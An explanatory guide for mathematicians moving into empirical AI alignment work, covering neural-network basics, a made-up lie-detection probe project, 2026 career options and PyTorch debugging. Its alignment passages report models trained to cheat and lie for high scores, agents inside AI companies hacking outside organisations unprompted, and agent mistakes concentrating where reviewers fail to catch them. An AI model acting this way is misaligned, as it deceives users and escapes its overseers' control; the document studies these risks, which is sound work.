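# Retraining mathematicians as machine-learning engineers for empirical alignment research

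## What empirical alignment research is and why mathematicians are moving into it

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes misaligned systems as ones that aim to do things people do not want. Empirical alignment researchers work on this problem by experimenting on existing AI systems. They test whether the systems behave as intended, look for the cause when they do not, and try ways of changing them. Theoretical alignment research uses definitions and theorems, often about systems that nobody has built yet, and plenty of work falls between the two.

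A modern AI system's behaviour comes from a numerical optimisation rather than a set of written rules. The people who run the optimisation often cannot predict the result, so experiments are necessary.

### Networks, training and language models

A neural network is a function from vectors to vectors, built by composing simple layers. A typical layer sends x to σ(Wx + b), where W is a matrix, b is a vector and σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each coordinate. The entries of every W and b are the network's parameters, θ, and a large network has billions of them. The vectors computed between input and output are the network's activations.

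Training is the search for a good θ. Engineers choose a loss, a number L(θ) that is large when the network's outputs on a set of examples are bad. A program then repeatedly replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small step size, estimating the gradient each time from a small random batch of examples. L is not convex, and no theorem guarantees that the procedure will find a useful θ for a network of this size, though in practice it usually does.

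A language model is a network that takes text and gives a probability for each possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss is −log p, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. To write text, a program draws a token from the distribution, appends it and runs the model again.

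Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token and updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, an attention step adds to every position a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones, with weights that depend on the vectors. A small ordinary neural network also acts on each position separately. After the last layer, a linear map turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token, and a normalising function turns the scores into probabilities.

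Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and to earn high scores on tasks, as judged by people or programs. A lot of alignment problems start here, because training pushes θ towards whatever scores well, which is not always what the scorer wanted. Paul Christiano, who co-invented one of the standard methods for this later training, gave a series of lectures on the danger. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports his view that current methods produce models that increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly. Researchers can test whether a particular model does this and whether anyone can catch it.

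### A small project from question to write-up

Two people could investigate in a few weeks whether a language model's activations show when it gives a false answer. The project below is a made-up example of a real line of work, with realistic numbers. 80,000 Hours includes a paper on finding latent knowledge in language models among its examples of interpretability research, the study of why AI systems do what they do.

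The two researchers start by reading, since somebody has usually tried something similar. Then they have to define "false". They want cases where the model answers a plain question correctly but gives a wrong answer when the circumstances change. This excludes simple mistakes, such as getting the date of a battle wrong because the training text had the wrong date. So they collect 2,000 factual questions and ask the model each one twice, once plainly and once with an instruction to mislead the user. They keep the 1,500 questions that the model answers correctly when asked plainly and falsely under the instruction, which gives them 3,000 answers, half of them true. Building this data set takes longer than it sounds, because they have to sort out refusals, hedged answers and questions with two defensible answers.

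Next, the researchers write a program that runs the model on a GPU, a processor that does many arithmetic operations in parallel, and saves one activation vector h for each answer, taken from a middle layer at the last token. Suppose h has 4,096 coordinates. The researchers then fit a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. This probe is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an answer is false as 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))). They fit w and b on 2,000 of the vectors and hold back the other 1,000, keeping both answers to each question in the same set.

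A mathematician will quickly see why the probe has to be tested on vectors it wasn't fitted to. A hyperplane can split 2,000 points in general position in 4,096 dimensions into any two groups, so the probe could fit even random labels perfectly. On the 1,000 held-out vectors, it gets 94% right, where guessing would get 50%.

Every false answer in the data came with an instruction to mislead, so the probe may be detecting traces of that instruction. Before writing the paper, the researchers build a second, smaller set in which the model plays a salesman with a reason to hide a defect, and nothing in the prompt tells it to lie. Half the answers are again false. The same probe, with w and b unchanged, gets 68%. Part of what it learned carries over to the new set, but a good part of the 94% probably came from the prompt. The researchers also repeat the fit with other seeds (the numbers that fix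 the random choices in a run) and compare the probe with a baseline, a simpler method that uses only the text of the answers.

The result they can write up is smaller than they hoped. In this model, at this layer, a linear probe tells true answers from false ones with 94% accuracy when an instruction causes the falsehood, and with 68% accuracy in one setting where no instruction does. They ask a colleague to check the draft for other explanations of the numbers, then publish it with the code and data.

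### Who does which part

Little of empirical alignment research would look like mathematics to a mathematician. 80,000 Hours warns that it involves a great deal of programming. Learning the maths generally matters much less than learning programming and basic practical machine learning.

The work divides roughly into three jobs. A research lead proposes projects, sets the direction and manages the people. In the example, the lead decides that the question is worth a few weeks, and ideally worries about the instruction before anyone has fitted anything. A research contributor mainly carries out the work, which here means building the data set, running the model and analysing the results. A research engineer mainly contributes code, for instance by getting the activation-saving program to work on a model too large for one GPU.

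These roles overlap. Many contributors to empirical research are engineers, and at some large labs the distinction between contributor and lead is becoming less clear. According to the 80,000 Hours guide, leads program less and need more research taste and theoretical understanding. The vast majority have a PhD, though contributors sometimes become leads without one. Parts of the guide date from 2022 and 2023, so its advice that contributors must be very good programmers predates today's coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code with little supervision.

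### What an experiment can establish

An experiment changes how confident one should be in a statement, rather than settling it as a proof does. The size of that change is partly a matter of judgement.

Suppose that before the salesman test, one of the researchers gave a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to the hypothesis that the activations carry a signal of falsehood itself, whatever prompted it. She thinks a score as high as 68% is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by four, which makes them even, so she should now give the hypothesis a 50% chance. If her colleague also starts at 20% but thinks the factor is two, he ends up at 33%. No calculation will change his mind, though a further experiment might.

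Claims that something never happens are hard to support by experiment. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate p could still be about 0.3%, since (1 − p)^1000 only falls below 5% once p exceeds that. At that rate, a model that handles a million similar requests a day could fail 3,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that requests come from the same distribution as the tests, which is a large assumption when users are inventive and models may behave differently under test. But one well-documented case of a model lying to its user is enough to refute the claim that it never does, just as a counterexample refutes a conjecture.

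This limit is the main argument for theory. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, starts from the premise that testing is crucial for finding failures but cannot establish that important classes of them are absent. Its founders, who include the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, want to repeat what happened in cryptography, where researchers stopped patching broken ciphers, defined security precisely and built schemes that meet the definition under stated assumptions. Proofs of this kind would be much better evidence than tests if they could get them. But a theorem covers only what its definitions cover, and nobody has a definition of honesty that is both precise and checkable on a network with billions of parameters. In the discussion under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum post by an academic mathematician, one commenter judged many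 of the theoretical problems in alignment to be either ill-defined or intractable, and a working mathematician who had tried some of them agreed.

Alignment groups used to recruit mathematicians mainly for this kind of theory. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* recalls that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, pitched alignment as more of a maths problem than a programming one around 2012 to 2014, and later mostly gave up on finishing its technical agenda in time. 80,000 Hours still points people with very strong mathematical backgrounds towards theory, but notes that there are fewer jobs in it.

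### Why interest rose in 2026

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called arguably the best-known problem in discrete geometry. In July, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that the company's Claude Fable model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. OpenAI announced solutions to ten more open problems in August. An AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem followed in September. In *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, Howlett (2026) counts it as the first Millennium Prize Problem solved in 20 years. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these problems in 2000.

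Mathematicians drew different conclusions. Terence Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia on 24 July that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices", as Howlett reports. But many of the more than 20 mathematicians whom Understanding AI interviewed at the congress were optimistic about their own work, at least in the near term. Yu Deng, one of that year's Fields medalists, expected AI to take over technical details while people supplied new theories and frameworks. Those interviews predate the September result.

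Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress for his part in proving the André–Oort conjecture, took the other view. He expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" very soon at what professional mathematicians do. In 2025 he had co-written a paper on the ways AI could lead to the deaths of most or all people. At a press conference on 23 July he announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, and he told Understanding AI the next day that he meant to use the publicity to direct people into AI safety. The timing helped somewhat, because OpenAI and Anthropic, as BetaKit noted that month, had both just disclosed that AI agents running inside the companies had hacked outside organisations without explicit instruction.

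In September he co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, and became its scientific director. Accounts differ on whether he started at OpenAI. According to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026), he took leave from Toronto to work there, but according to the introduction to Jackson's interview, *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, he founded the institute instead of taking the post. MAISI has an initial $10 million from the funder Coefficient Giving and plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, beginning in January 2027.

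Tsimerman is therefore an unusual example of a mathematician retraining as an engineer. MAISI is hiring theorists to build a theoretical foundation for AI safety, and Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes seminars and working groups that come from the habits of a university mathematics department. But one of his central questions is how to look at the numbers inside a neural network and extract what the network has learned, and it seems hard to make much progress on that without examining some networks.

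Mathematicians without permanent jobs face a more practical pressure. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs, conducted between 17 September and 8 October 2026. About 85% were graduate students. Most worked in pure mathematics and most were in the United States, though they came from nearly 60 institutions in several countries. Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of continuing in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

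That number is striking, but it calls for caution. The form spread through departmental mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings about AI may well have been more likely to fill it in, and Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check. Respondents reported which way the chance had moved but not how far, so someone who went from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has given up. On the other hand, nearly all the answers came in before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions to open problems, which probably didn't make anyone more optimistic.

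Mathematicians who want to leave the field also don't necessarily want to work on alignment. Brandenberger and colleagues published a random half of the free-text answers they received. In these, one respondent was considering a move into AI safety, but only if they became worried enough about existential risk and believed the move would make a difference. Another wondered about having to study something more applied. At least three thought the danger from AI made worries about the future of mathematics look small, which is a reason to work on alignment but doesn't show that they planned to. Some mathematicians who have already left took other kinds of work. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes top mathematicians joining OpenAI without having considered the risk of extinction for five minutes. The post mainly aimed to talk such people out of joining the leading AI companies, with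 recruiting any of them to alignment research as a stretch goal.

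## Deciding whether to retrain, and how far

A mathematician who wants to work on alignment can stay in theory, do theory and test it with their own experiments, or become mainly an engineer. These roles can overlap. When the research group Timaeus (2026) advertised for theorists, experimentalists and engineers in the spring, it expected many of its best scientists not to fit neatly into one profile.

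A quantity from Timaeus's field, singular learning theory, shows how the jobs differ. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) explains that the set of parameters whose loss is within ε of the best possible has a volume that shrinks like ε^λ, up to a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient, and a small λ means that good parameters are plentiful. For the loss w² on a line, the set is an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. For the two-parameter loss a²b² on a square, λ is still 1/2 rather than 1, because the loss is zero along both axes.

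A theorist proves theorems about λ, for instance that a Bayesian learner's expected error after n samples is about λ/n. Someone who also does experimental work estimates λ while a small network trains, and checks whether the estimate jumps when the network learns something new. An engineer gets the estimator to run on a model with 100 billion parameters.

### Staying in theory

Dovetail is a small group working on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is. Its researchers look for useful formal definitions, prove theorems about them and read papers together. This work doesn't involve machine learning as such. Applicants need to be ready for research at the level of graduate mathematics, but they don't need any other particular knowledge. However, Dovetail estimates that newcomers take about six weeks to get up to speed, and its fellowship lasts ten weeks.

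In late November 2026, the steadiest opening was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley, which takes visiting researchers year-round, usually for ten weeks. Most of its team started as visitors, and the bar for going straight into a permanent job is much higher. Most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background. Machine-learning experience helps, but ARC doesn't require it.

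Other theory posts are open only some of the time. ARC paused hiring in April 2025 and expected to reopen around August. Dovetail's 2026 fellowship, which paid £30 an hour to people living in the UK, closed on 17 May. Principia, a London group that studies models of learning simple enough to solve exactly, advertised two or three six-month posts. Such short contracts suit people who can take leave from a permanent job better than postdocs who depend on the income. The same is true of grants such as those from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has funded outside work on predicting and steering how networks train.

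### Theory with one's own experiments

In this kind of role, a researcher spends the week alternating between deriving predictions and testing them on neural networks. In its March 2026 *Research Scientist* advertisement, Simplex sought candidates with mathematical rigour and a willingness to work directly on real models, ideally people who switch easily between theory and experiment. Timaeus wanted a statistician who could design sampling algorithms, diagnose why they fail to converge, and run them on anything from toy models to large language models.

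The mathematician has to learn PyTorch (the Python library used for most of this research code), some statistics, and how to design a fair comparison, but doesn't have to learn to maintain a large codebase. Even philosophers now get this kind of job. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listed a *Research Scientist (Philosophy)* post at Resolution, with a deadline of 30 September, for someone to connect conceptual questions to experiments and training methods.

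### Becoming mainly an engineer

Research engineers build the pipelines that other people's experiments run on, keep shared code working, and scale small experiments up to large models. Timaeus required a strong software background and a record of building research infrastructure or production systems. Few mathematicians have this experience, and gaining it takes longer than learning PyTorch.

According to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* listing, in mid-November Resolution was offering from $236,000 a year at the lowest level to $930,000 at the highest for in-person work. The page also lists eight similar jobs, at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Apollo Research and elsewhere. None is a theory post, though the board presumably chose them because they resemble an engineering job. According to the 80,000 Hours career guide, theory posts are scarcest for people who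 are not leading the research.

### The argument for theory

Levine addresses mathematicians with no experience in AI safety, and thinks much of what they can offer comes before a model is trained, in defining what it should do and how to measure that. His example is a tool for proving inequalities. It returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the user meant, and it scores well only because the benchmark is full of short template problems. More training on the same benchmark would fix neither fault. Two networks can also give the same answers on every input like those they were trained on while computing them differently, and a test made of such inputs can't distinguish the networks.

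Vanessa Kosoy, who left a career in software to work on alignment theory, argued in an interview with Will Petillo from before mid-2024 that enough trial and error will eventually produce capable agents, as evolution did, but that no similar process leads them to adopt human values. An AI strong enough to defend people against a dangerous one would also have to plan far outside its training data, where nobody knows whether it would keep behaving well. Regulation could delay the dangerous systems, and she thinks the best use of the delay is to develop a mathematical theory of agents. Her overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), describes the open research directions and a hypothetical protocol for an AI that learns a user's values and acts on them.

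The strength of this argument depends on how much time there is. Kosoy expected multiple decades before AI posed an existential risk. Resolution's founders think superintelligence may arrive in the next few years. Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, concedes that the team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and ranks efforts to delay it above technical research in general. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, is more hopeful. He told 80,000 Hours that the missing definitions may be fairly shallow, in which case very good theorists could make progress within six months or a year. Few first-rate theorists have tried, so it is hard to say he's wrong, but someone who doubts both that there are decades left and that the definitions are shallow has little reason to do pure theory.

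### The argument for experiments

Experiments can reveal problems that nobody had thought to look for. Irving's field, scalable oversight, tries to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. One proposal has two systems debate a question in front of a human judge, in the hope that the honest one will win. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested this with pairs of human debaters, who argued over physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. She found flaws in the rules, fixed them and ran the experiment again, until she found a flaw she couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument containing an error that neither side could locate, and the judge had no good reason to reject it. Although Irving says a theoretical model of this problem is easy to write down, it took an experiment to find it. There is no good solution yet.

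Theorists in this field also get less help from their colleagues than they would in a mathematics department. *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?* points out that mathematicians and physicists have developed a shared sense of what good theory looks like and when to stop theorising and calculate, and that AI researchers haven't. A mathematician could spend a year on an elegant definition before learning that it describes nothing anyone will build, which an experiment on a small network can sometimes show in an afternoon.

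Still, fast feedback about today's models may be the wrong kind. Irving reports that when language models debate each other, their accuracy drops sharply after a couple of turns, whereas people can argue for hours. So we can learn little about a debate between much stronger models from an experiment on current ones. He wants some experiments to be small and designed around an obstacle that theory predicts, and these need someone who can do both theory and experiments.

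### Whether AI makes engineering a poor investment

A common argument against retraining is that coding agents now write most research code, so a mathematician who spends two years becoming a decent programmer will end up competing with them. The usual reply is that AI now proves theorems too, so staying in mathematics doesn't avoid the competition. Resolution's founders base their whole plan on both the rapid improvement in coding agents since late 2025 and AI's more recent progress in research mathematics.

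A person has a comparative advantage in the work for which they give up the least, so it matters which parts of a job AI speeds up. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 80 spent writing code and 20 spent deciding what to run and checking the results. If an agent makes writing the code ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours, and deciding and checking take up 71% of that time. The arithmetic is the same if the 80 hours are spent on proofs and an agent makes those ten times faster.

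This fits what employers were asking for. Timaeus described its bottleneck as verification and supervision, and favoured people who had supervised graduate students, because they know how to judge work they didn't produce and where to look for mistakes. Many mathematicians have this experience. But checking an agent's work is hard. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that training will concentrate an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that many won't look like human mistakes. A mathematician who has never seen an experiment go wrong is poorly prepared to find these mistakes.

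Irving expects the human part of theory to be finding good definitions, while machines prove conjectures or find counterexamples. That division may not last long, because AI models have already posed problems and refereed proofs, which is work that senior mathematicians do. Levine recounts that in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems for him in one night. While auditing them, an OpenAI model found a gap in the published proof of a theorem by Andrew Critch, who then corrected the theorem's hypothesis.

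The case against engineering is about half right. Spending two years becoming a fluent programmer looks like a bad bet for most mathematicians, and so does a career of proving lemmas that someone else has clearly stated. Spending a few months learning to design and check experiments looks much safer, because that skill will be useful whether AI masters programming or proving first. People who already like building software are an exception. Timaeus expected engineering to matter more as it automated its research, since someone has to build the automation.

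### Money without places

Resolution has the largest theory budget of any employer named here. It announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. In the same announcement, it invited theorists, experimentalists and engineers to apply.

Yet a mathematician leaving a mathematical physics postdoc for AI safety wrote in a forum comment that Resolution's learning theory team wasn't taking new applications. By this account, applicants had overwhelmed the team, and Resolution was putting its hiring managers' time into less developed areas. This is one person's report, and nothing Resolution has published confirms or denies it. It is consistent with Resolution's other hiring, though, since the philosophy post it advertised and the agent foundations team it set up are both outside learning theory.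 Resolution was also growing fast. The launch post gave a target of 40 to 80 staff in two years, while the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Operations Staff* listing, from July, mentioned more than 60 in six months.

The pause may not matter much to a newcomer, because Resolution never planned to hire people who still need substantial mentorship. Its founders admit that this could hurt early-career researchers. Gillen's team will also recruit experienced people before interns and juniors. A tenured geometer with a record of finding new problems could reasonably write to Resolution now. A third-year graduate student would do better to try ARC's visits or a mentored programme, and should assume that the money won't reach them for a while.

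### Joining an AI company

Engineering skills can also lead mathematicians to jobs at AI companies. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post by an academic, accuses top mathematicians of taking these jobs without thinking about the risks, though nobody has counted how many do. One reply to the post suggests that mathematicians in particular might miss the danger because they work in a field where it is hard to make a problem worse, except by giving bad advice to others working on it. It is easy to make things worse in AI, since the same skills that help a safety team can speed up development of the systems the team worries about.

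A mathematician could still join one of the companies despite this objection. Resolution's founders chose to stay independent, but even they think that people with close access to the strongest models are best placed to tackle some problems. Working elsewhere doesn't remove the risk either. Gillen worried that Resolution's own automation research might advance AI capabilities. Before accepting any job, a mathematician ought to be able to say what the team's results will be used for and what would make them leave. The academic who wrote the post has found that talking persuades people, at least among friends, and about 20 colleagues and students now put the chance of catastrophe above 5%.

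### A three-week trial

A small replication is a quick way to find out which kind of work suits someone. A good candidate is a toy model by Elhage and colleagues that Levine describes, which trains in minutes on a laptop. The input x has m coordinates, nearly all of them zero. The network compresses x into n dimensions as Wx and is trained to reconstruct it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction that represents one coordinate, or feature. With five features in two dimensions, the directions can form a regular pentagon, and the goal of the replication is to reproduce it.

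Levine poses an open question about this model, which is whether adding a penalty on the average squared inner product between columns lowers the coherence, the largest |cos θ| between any two directions. A mathematician can settle by hand the special case of four features in the plane, with unit-length columns, b = 0 and one feature active at a time. Since ReLU removes negative interference, the error is zero exactly when all the directions are at least 90° apart, which forces them to form a square. A square contains opposite directions, so its coherence is 1, the highest possible. But its average squared inner product is 1/3, and no four unit vectors in the plane have a lower one, because WWᵀ is a 2×2 matrix with trace 4 and its squared entries must sum to at least 8. The square therefore still minimizes the loss after the penalty is added, and the coherence stays at 1. It would take more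 algebra or an experiment to find out whether this also holds when the lengths and b can vary and several features are active.

Suppose a topologist spends 20 hours a week on this for three weeks, with help from a coding agent, and keeps a log. The numbers are invented.

| Task | Hours | Wanted to continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, and writing out the loss by hand | 6 | Yes |
| Installing PyTorch and getting a first run | 5 | No |
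| Plotting the directions for ten seeds | 7 | Yes |
| Working out why three seeds gave a square and dropped a feature | 14 | Yes, after a bad first day |
| Running the penalty experiment | 10 | Mostly |
| Proving the special case | 9 | Yes |
| Writing it up | 9 | No |

This log suggests that work combining theory with experiments would suit her. If she had enjoyed only the proof, staying in theory would probably be better. If she had kept putting off the proof to make the runs faster, she might like engineering.

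She should decide before starting what would count against retraining. Slow coding shouldn't count, nor should a penalty that has no effect. It is a bad sign if she can't explain after 60 hours why anyone should believe her plots. Most of the job is caring which explanation of a result is right, so it is a worse sign if she accepted the agent's first explanation for the three odd seeds because she didn't care whether it was correct.

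A three-week trial is too short to show whether she would be good at the work. 80,000 Hours warns that people can come to enjoy work after they become good at it. It also quotes an old rule of thumb that Google DeepMind's safety team would probably be interested in interviewing anyone who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. If the first trial goes badly, she should try one more, on a different problem and preferably with a partner who has done this before. If she still avoids looking into the random seeds that give odd results, she should keep her present job or apply to ARC as a theorist.

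## Learning to write and check neural-network code

A mathematician who wants to run experiments on neural networks needs to learn Python with version control, tensors, automatic differentiation, the training loop and a small transformer, roughly in that order. The mathematics is easy for someone with a mathematics degree. Most of the effort goes into getting code to do what one meant and noticing when it doesn't. In their advice on prerequisites for mechanistic interpretability (explaining a network's behaviour by the computations inside it), Nanda and Smith tell learners to write code and play with it rather than concentrate on understanding concepts.

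### Five steps and a test for each

| Step | Ready to move on when the learner can |
|---|---|
| Python and version control | regenerate last week's plot exactly, from the version of the code that made it |
| Tensors and broadcasting | predict the shape of every intermediate result in a ten-line program before running it |
| Automatic differentiation | write a version for single numbers, with addition and multiplication, and match PyTorch's gradients |
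| Training loop | write one from a blank file, and say what would happen if each line were missing |
| Small transformer | write GPT-2, load its published weights and match the outputs of an existing implementation |

The first step requires only basic Python: functions, loops, lists, dictionaries, simple classes and reading files. Git, a version-control program, stores successive versions of a project. This matters more in research than in coursework, because a plot is hard to defend if the code that produced it has since changed and nobody recorded how.

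A tensor, in machine-learning code, is an array of numbers with one or more axes. It has no transformation law, and mathematicians can forget what the word means elsewhere. Broadcasting is the rule that lets PyTorch combine tensors of different shapes. PyTorch lines the shapes up from the right and stretches any axis of length 1 to fit. This is convenient, and it is also a common source of wrong answers:

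```python
pred = torch.tensor([[1.], [2.], [3.]])   # shape (3, 1)
target = torch.tensor([1., 2., 3.])       # shape (3,)
((pred - target) ** 2).mean()             # 1.3333
```

Every prediction is right, so the mean squared error should be 0. But PyTorch has stretched both tensors to 3 × 3 and compared each prediction with every target. Of the nine squared differences, three are 0, four are 1 and two are 4, so their mean is 12/9. A model that predicted 2 every time would score 2/3, which is lower than the perfect model's loss. Training on this loss therefore pushes the network towards predicting the average target whatever the input, and the loss still falls as it does so.

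Automatic differentiation is the chain rule applied by a program. PyTorch records each operation as the code runs, then works backwards through the record to compute the gradient. For f(a, b) = a²b² at the point (1, 2), the gradient is (2ab², 2a²b) = (8, 4), and a learner can confirm the 8 by computing (f(1 + h, 2) − f(1 − h, 2)) / 2h for a small h. PyTorch also adds each new gradient to the old one unless the program clears it, so running the same calculation twice gives (16, 8) with no warning.

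The training loop is where that matters:

```python
for step in range(1000):
    optimizer.zero_grad()          # clear the old gradient
    loss = loss_fn(model(x), y)    # run the model and score it
    loss.backward()                # compute the new gradient
    optimizer.step()               # change the parameters
```

A good first exercise is to generate 1,000 points from y = 3x + 2 with a little noise, check that the loop recovers the 3 and the 2, and then delete one line at a time. Without the last line, the loss never changes, which is easy to spot. If the first line is missing, old gradients accumulate and each step goes partly in an outdated direction, but on an easy problem the loop may still reach roughly the right answer.

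The last step is to write a transformer. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a good target because its weights are public and its smallest version has only about 124 million parameters. The ARENA bootcamp has exercises in which learners build this model piece by piece. If a learner's code, with the public weights loaded, gives the same scores as an existing implementation up to rounding error, it is very likely correct. Someone who passes this test knows enough to start on research code without first studying web development, databases or competition algorithms.

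### Why wrong code still runs

PyTorch checks that shapes fit together, but it can't check that an axis means what the programmer thinks it means or that the loss measures what the experiment is about. Andrej Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) gives examples of bugs that don't crash the program. In one, the program flips some training images left to right but doesn't flip their labels. The network can still work pretty well, because it can learn to recognise a flipped image and flip its own prediction. In another, the programmer means to limit the size of the gradients but limits the loss instead, which makes training ignore the unusual examples. Karpathy concludes that a misconfigured network will usually train but silently work a bit worse.

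The reason is that training is a search. A bug changes the function L(θ) that the program minimises, and the search then finds parameters that do well on the changed function, which often partly compensates for the bug. A false lemma usually breaks the proof that depends on it, at least once somebody reads it closely, but training with a bug just produces different weights.

"A bit worse" is a serious problem for alignment research, because many of its results are differences of a few percentage points between two conditions. A bug that affects one condition more than the other can create or hide such a difference. Code that only runs a finished model can also contain bugs that don't stop it from printing numbers. Lab slides from the Czech Technical University in Prague list three common ones: not loading the trained weights, preparing the inputs differently than in training, and not switching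 the model to evaluation mode, which turns off the random steps used in training.

### The attention formula in code

A transformer's attention step starts with three learned matrices, which turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. For one sequence of T tokens, stack these as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, where queries and keys have d coordinates. Then

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V.

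The entry of QKᵀ/√d in row i and column j is the score of key j for query i. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the dimension, since a dot product of two vectors with d independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1 has variance d. The mask M is 0 where j ≤ i and −∞ where j > i, so that no position can use a later one, and a model with this mask is called causal. Softmax turns a list of scores s into positive weights e^(s_j)/Σ e^(s_k) that sum to 1. It is applied along each row, which the formula doesn't show because everyone who writes it assumes this.

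The arrays in the code have two more axes, one for the texts processed together in a batch and one for the attention steps, or heads, that each layer runs in parallel.

| Symbol | Name in the code | Axes, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Q | `q` | batch, head, query position, coordinate |
| K | `k` | batch, head, key position, coordinate |
| V | `v` | batch, head, key position, coordinate |
| QKᵀ/√d + M | `scores` | batch, head, query position, key position |
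| softmax of the scores | `weights` | batch, head, query position, key position |
| output | `weights @ v` | batch, head, query position, coordinate |

```python
import math, torch

def attention(q, k, v):
    T, d = q.shape[-2:]
    scores = q @ k.transpose(-2, -1) / math.sqrt(d)
    later = torch.ones(T, T, device=q.device).triu(1).bool()
    scores = scores.masked_fill(later, float("-inf"))
    weights = scores.softmax(dim=-1)    # over keys
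    return weights @ v, weights
```

PyTorch counts axes from the end with negative numbers, so `dim=-1` is the key axis and `dim=-2` is the query axis. Both have length T, so swapping them causes no error and changes no shape.

In an example with two tokens, the scores are (0, −∞) for the first query and (0, ln 3) for the second. Softmax over keys normalizes each row. The first row becomes (1, 0), since e^(−∞) = 0. In the second row, the exponentials are 1 and 3, so the weights are (1/4, 3/4). If the values are the single numbers 2 and 6, the outputs are 2 for the first position and 2/4 + 18/4 = 5 for the second.

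Softmax over queries instead normalizes each column. The first column holds 0 and 0, which gives 1/2 and 1/2. The second holds −∞ and ln 3, which gives 0 and 1. The rows of the weight matrix are then (1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1), which sum to 1/2 and 3/2. The outputs become 1 and 7, but a weighted average of 2 and 6 must lie between them. The distortion is larger in longer texts. With 1,024 tokens and equal unmasked scores, the first row sums to about 0.001 and the last to about 7.5.

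A network with this bug can still appear to train. A transformer adds the attention output to each position's existing vector, so the original information survives, and later layers can adapt to the odd scaling. The mask also seems to work, because every forbidden weight is still 0.

But the bug lets information flow from later tokens to earlier positions. The first position's weight on itself is e^(s₁₁)/(e^(s₁₁) + e^(s₂₁)), and s₂₁ depends on the second token, which the first position is supposed to predict. If s₁₁ is 0 and s₂₁ rises from 0 to ln 3, that weight falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The model can learn to use this signal during training, and its loss may then be lower than a correct model's. When the model generates text, the next token doesn't exist yet, so the signal isn't available.

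The test takes a few lines:

```python
def check_rows(weights):
    sums = weights.sum(dim=-1)
    torch.testing.assert_close(sums, torch.ones_like(sums))

scores = torch.tensor([[0., float("-inf")], [0., math.log(3)]])
check_rows(scores.softmax(dim=-1))    # passes
check_rows(scores.softmax(dim=-2))    # fails: sums are 0.5 and 1.5
```

The test can't distinguish the two versions if all the scores are 0 and there is no mask, because every weight is then 1/2 under either version. Someone who has confused the axes may also write `dim=-2` in the test, in which case the wrong code passes and the right code fails. Comparing the weights with (1, 0) and (1/4, 3/4) as well would catch this mistake, because those values are calculated by hand and don't depend on how the axes are numbered.

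### Checks on the whole model

An untrained language model should give every token about the same probability. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each should get about 1/50,257, and the loss should start close to ln(50257) ≈ 10.82. Real networks start slightly above that because their initial scores vary a little. If the scores behave like independent random numbers with standard deviation σ, the starting loss is about ln(50257) + σ²/2, so a starting loss of 12.8 suggests a σ of about 2 and an output layer whose initial weights are too large. A starting loss of 5.4 can't reflect skill, and might mean that half the positions are padding, which adds nothing to the total loss but still counts when the program divides by the number of positions. If the loss is near 10.8 for a model that is supposed to be trained, the weights probably never loaded.

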